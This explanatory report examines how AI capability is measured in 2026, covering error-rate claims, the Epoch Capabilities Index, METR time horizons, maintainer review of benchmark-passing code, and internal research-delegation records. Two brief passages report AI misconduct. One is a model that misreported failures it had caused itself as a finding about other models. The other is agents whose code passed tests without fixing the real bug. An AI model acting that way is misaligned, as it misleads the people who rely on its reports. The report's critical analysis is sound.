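"Predecessor" is also ambiguous. In August, OpenAI was using two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new one in ChatGPT and the July version in its coding and work products. If the August version was the more accurate of the two, halving its errors would be more impressive than halving the July version's. A reader also can't combine the gains to conclude that GPT-6 Sol makes 80% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, because the questions, grader or settings may have changed between the tests.

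Search access matters for both the model and the grader. OpenAI's grader could use the web in August, and the company attributed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to better use of the sources it finds. GPT-6 Sol's results from memory were much less impressive. Artificial Analysis reports that on AA-Omniscience, it gave a wrong answer to 60% of the questions it did not get right.

Finally, a relative change should be reported with the absolute one. Falls in the error rate from 5% to 1% and from 50% to 10% are both "80% fewer" errors, but the first is 4 percentage points and the second is 40. OpenAI has a reason to emphasise ratios, since its prompts are deliberately difficult and the absolute rates would make the models look worse than they are in everyday use. But Luna's results show that a ratio can also change from one set of prompts to another.

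The figures reported for GPT-6.1 Sol a week later were more informative. At low effort, the share of responses with at least one factual error fell from 11.4% to 7.7%, a drop of 3.7 points, or 32%. Readers can see both rates, the effort setting and the unit being counted, but they still need the number of responses. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions, each would have needed about 480 responses for a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

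### Joining many tests into one index

An index combines many tests, so it depends less on the faults of any one. The simplest kind is a weighted average, and the choice of tests and weights can determine which model ranks higher. Argon was about two points ahead of Opus 5.5 on the Vals AI index but eight points behind on Artificial Analysis' index, 50 to 58.

A weighted average also requires every model to take every test. This is impractical over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and nobody runs old models on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this with a statistical model, which Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes. The predicted score of a model m on a benchmark b is

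score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A fitting program finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once.

For example, let α be 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. On the easy one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the hard one, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C one unit above B. The index therefore places C three units above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. Only B links them here, but in practice many overlapping models and benchmarks provide such links.

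The index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. An early version gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, and the current one gives it about 150, so a value of 150 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one with 75.

### Can one model be "twice as capable" as another?

The Epoch index illustrates Lewis's objection that measures of AI have no unit comparable to the degree Celsius. Its fitted curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% count as two. A different curve would give different intervals, and the data provide little basis for choosing between curves. In Epoch AI's comparison, its curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8%.

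Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall trend. A more serious one is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. The index showed faster progress from 2024, when the first models trained to reason appeared, but many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared then too. Lewis found that scores on benchmarks from 2024 onwards rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability, on average, as scores on earlier ones. The index can correct for this only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which is doubtful. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the tests. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would also fit it.

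Readers can still rank models. If one scores higher than another on many sound tests, it is probably better at that kind of work. Lewis objects to claims about how much better it is, such as "twice as capable" and "progress is accelerating".

Task length can be measured in hours of human time, which have a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. Employers also pay for labour by the hour. Lewis accepts that doing tasks twice as long could reasonably count as being twice as productive, but denies that task length measures ability. METR's time horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined.

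Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in models' horizons may come more from how long tasks take people than from how AI is improving. Studies of human test-takers find that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. A child who has not learned the multiplication tables may take many times as long as an adult to do a sum, but that doesn't make the adult that many times better at mathematics. A model whose ability rose steadily would then have an exponentially growing horizon. METR's results fit this reading, because each additional 6 percentage points in a model's share of tasks completed roughly doubles its horizon.

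A task's length in hours also depends on whose time testers measure. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to provide the human times, so a task that took the hired people two hours could take the engineers 12 minutes. But a constant ratio between the groups does not affect doublings, so human time can still support a claim that a model now completes tasks twice as long, even when the length in hours is uncertain.

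## Whether test scores predict performance at work

Even if an agent's score of 80% on a coding benchmark is sound, it shows that the agent could handle 80% of a company's bug fixes only if three other conditions hold. The benchmark tasks must resemble the company's own work. The grader must check everything the company cares about. And the agent must be able to work without the unwritten knowledge that employees rely on, because benchmark tasks come with instructions that a stranger can follow.

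A test can rank models correctly for a job even if some of these premises are false. The premises matter most when someone uses a score to estimate how much of the job a model could do.

### Code that works but cannot be used

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared two ways of scoring the same code. Agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An automatic grader ran the tests that came with the human solution, as on SWE-bench. METR then picked one run per task at random, and people judged whether the project could accept the agent's change without substantial extra work. METR calls this holistic scoring.

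The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault: code that did not do its main job, too few tests for the new code, missing or wrong documentation, violations of the project's formatting and typing rules, and other quality problems. The automatic grader checks only for the first. Agents often wrote working code that the project could not easily use because it was poorly tested, badly formatted or low in general quality.

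The study is too small to give a reliable rate. If half of 18 changes had such faults, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 73%. Some of the faults are also easy to fix, since a program can correct formatting. The result is better evidence that automatic graders miss these faults than that agents cannot avoid them.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Parker Whitfill and three colleagues had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

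Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so as a baseline the study also had them review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. Rejections of these fixes showed how strict or erratic the reviewing was. If maintainers accepted 80% of the human fixes and 40% of an agent's, for example, the agent's adjusted rate would be 50% (40 divided by 80).

After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Their acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. Some of the rejected changes were badly written and some broke other code. The Decoder reports that many had functional errors, where the agent passed the tests without fixing the underlying fault. These errors are more serious than bad formatting because users would still have the bug.

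The study compared an agent's first draft with the final, accepted version of a human fix. Human programmers normally get comments on a first version and revise it, but the agents could not. An agent that could respond to reviewers might have done much better, and METR does not present the result as a basic limit on what the agents can do.

It is also unclear how to apply the result to newer models. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Subtracting 24 points would put its acceptance rate at 71%, and halving its score would put it at about 48%, but the study does not show that either correction still holds. The study found some evidence that acceptance by maintainers had improved more slowly than benchmark scores, though daily.dev describes that finding as weaker than the main one.

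### Epoch AI's own work

Repairing open-source code is one narrow kind of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test built from jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The model has to find the relevant context and use the organisation's tools. Epoch scores the result against a list of requirements it would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

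In October 2026, the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the task requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

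The requirements a model fails may be the hardest ones, so a model that meets 65% of them is not necessarily two thirds of the way to doing the job. Epoch also needs every requirement to be met. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model would have to meet each one about 93% of the time to meet all ten half the time.

On the other hand, the test leaves out some work that models can already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the models will always fail most of what remains. Hong's November result, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the employee standard, therefore doesn't show how well models would do across all of Epoch's work.

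The two models that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index also did best on Epoch's work tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points on the index and Fable 5.1 164, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. But a reader could not have learned from the index that the top two models' work would need correcting.

### Tasks that call for judgement

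The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks with no automatic grader. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar set of rated arguments, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

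The models were improving at this work too. METR rated the evaluation designs of recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is consistent with the finding that none was useful, since a competent design may still add nothing to what METR's staff would have written. But the ratings are opinions on a scale without units, so they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for software. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

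One explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning suits work that a program can check immediately, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance in a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

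### OpenAI's records of delegated research

All the studies described so far used tasks chosen to test models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, instead used tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave coding agents in their daily work. These figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

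| Estimated time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

In OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure, and task lengths were estimates. Nobody timed people on these tasks or ran a fixed set of tests. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Those sessions probably included a disproportionate share of open-ended work, so the success rates may be too high for the full range of tasks. OpenAI used an updated method in November, which could also have raised or lowered the figures.

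OpenAI warns that the rise since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone, because researchers may have changed what they delegated. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder jobs as their trust grew, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit an agent.

Success without help is also a strict measure of usefulness, because it excludes tasks that agents complete with some human help. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade-off, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the coding agents. So researchers can value an agent highly even if it fails at most long tasks when left alone.

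### Naam's thirty-three-fold gap

Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. The time horizon at 80% success that Naam projects from the Epoch Capabilities Index is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

These ratios are fairer than the ratio of 133 quoted earlier because they use matching models on both sides. The earlier ratio compares OpenAI's internal data with the best model from any company, which makes the gap four times as large.

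The choice of 80% success also matters. The horizons below come from fitting METR's curve to the two rows of OpenAI's table, using the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the typical task lengths.

| Horizon from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

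The 16-minute estimate is close to Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes. It is much less certain than the 50% figure because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks it is based on. The table also shows that how fast the horizon appears to grow depends heavily on the success rate chosen. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tests. At 80%, it hardly grew, which agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown far more slowly than the projections.

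The gap in length is also smaller at 50%. If Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, as reported, it is 18 times the October figure. The difference is still very large, and several different kinds of quantities contribute to it.

METR discards or repairs impossible tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible, such as a speed-up that the hardware does not allow. Naam lists this among critics' objections. Such requests could greatly lower the measured 80% horizon. If 10% of the requests in both of OpenAI's ranges were impossible, the 80% horizon for the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes instead of 16, and it would be 44 minutes if 20% were impossible.

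Part of the 33-fold gap may come from whose time defines a task's length. METR times newcomers to a project, who on some tasks took about ten times as long as the project's own engineers. OpenAI estimates the time "a human" would need. If that means a researcher who knows the company's systems, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could count as two hours by METR's method, and the gap would shrink to about threefold. No one has measured how much longer newcomers would take at OpenAI, so the gap might not shrink at all, or it might shrink more than tenfold.

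Converting the index score into a horizon also adds an error, but a small one compared with the factor of 33. METR's tasks are mainly software tasks, and Lee reports that Astra scores 164 on the software part of the index, two points below its overall score. A comparison of GPT-5 and Astra suggests that the horizon doubles with every four or five points, so using the overall score would make Astra's projected horizon about a third too long.

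These differences could explain most of the gap, but an employer should not correct for all of them, because real employees also receive vague and impossible requests, and an agent that replaces an employee would have to recognise such requests. Naam's warning against using benchmark horizons to predict unaided work is therefore sound, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The evidence that progress at work is much slower is weaker, because it depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but Naam points out that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

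### Large projects with a built-in check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to have transformative effects, but at a pace set mainly by how quickly people and organisations change.

The strongest evidence that success on benchmarks extends to real work comes from software that agents finished in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of the Bun project into Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer directed most of the work, spent about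 $120,000 on AI, and estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a team a year or two.

These projects are real work, unlike exam questions, but a rewrite is unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both programs on the same input and compare the results, and it does not have to decide which features users need. The projects show that agents can do checkable work on a very large scale with some supervision, a conclusion that Kapoor and colleagues could readily accept.

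Models have also improved at checkable tasks outside code. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks at all, and people working with AI took 181 minutes to complete the set. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 working alone completed all but one in under ten minutes.

There is good evidence for a gap between the two kinds of work. The results on Epoch's tasks and METR's judgement tasks fit it, as does the range from 79% to 25% in OpenAI's records, although code for serving models is not the most open-ended work in that list. It is less clear whether the gap is growing, because the ratings of evaluation designs have been rising too. Testers would need to measure both kinds of work over time on a common scale to show that it is.

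### What a newer model adds to a person's work

Employers who plan to give agents to their staff may care less about what the agents can do alone than about how much they help people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants all had eight hours of their own active time to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of a model) run faster.

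People given Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people given Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Models were assigned at random, so skilled researchers could not skew the result by choosing the newer one. The task was also fixed, which removes the doubt about delegation that affects OpenAI's records.

The experiment compares two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also covers only one task, whose result anyone can measure with a clock. Even with a large saving of time, the Fable group's final script might be only slightly faster than the other group's if most of the possible speed-up comes in the first few hours. METR describes such notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts.

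Estimates for a whole company are even less certain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The large difference between the two numbers is reasonable because the extra code is likely worth less than the code people would have written anyway.

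In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, it found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR had access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.
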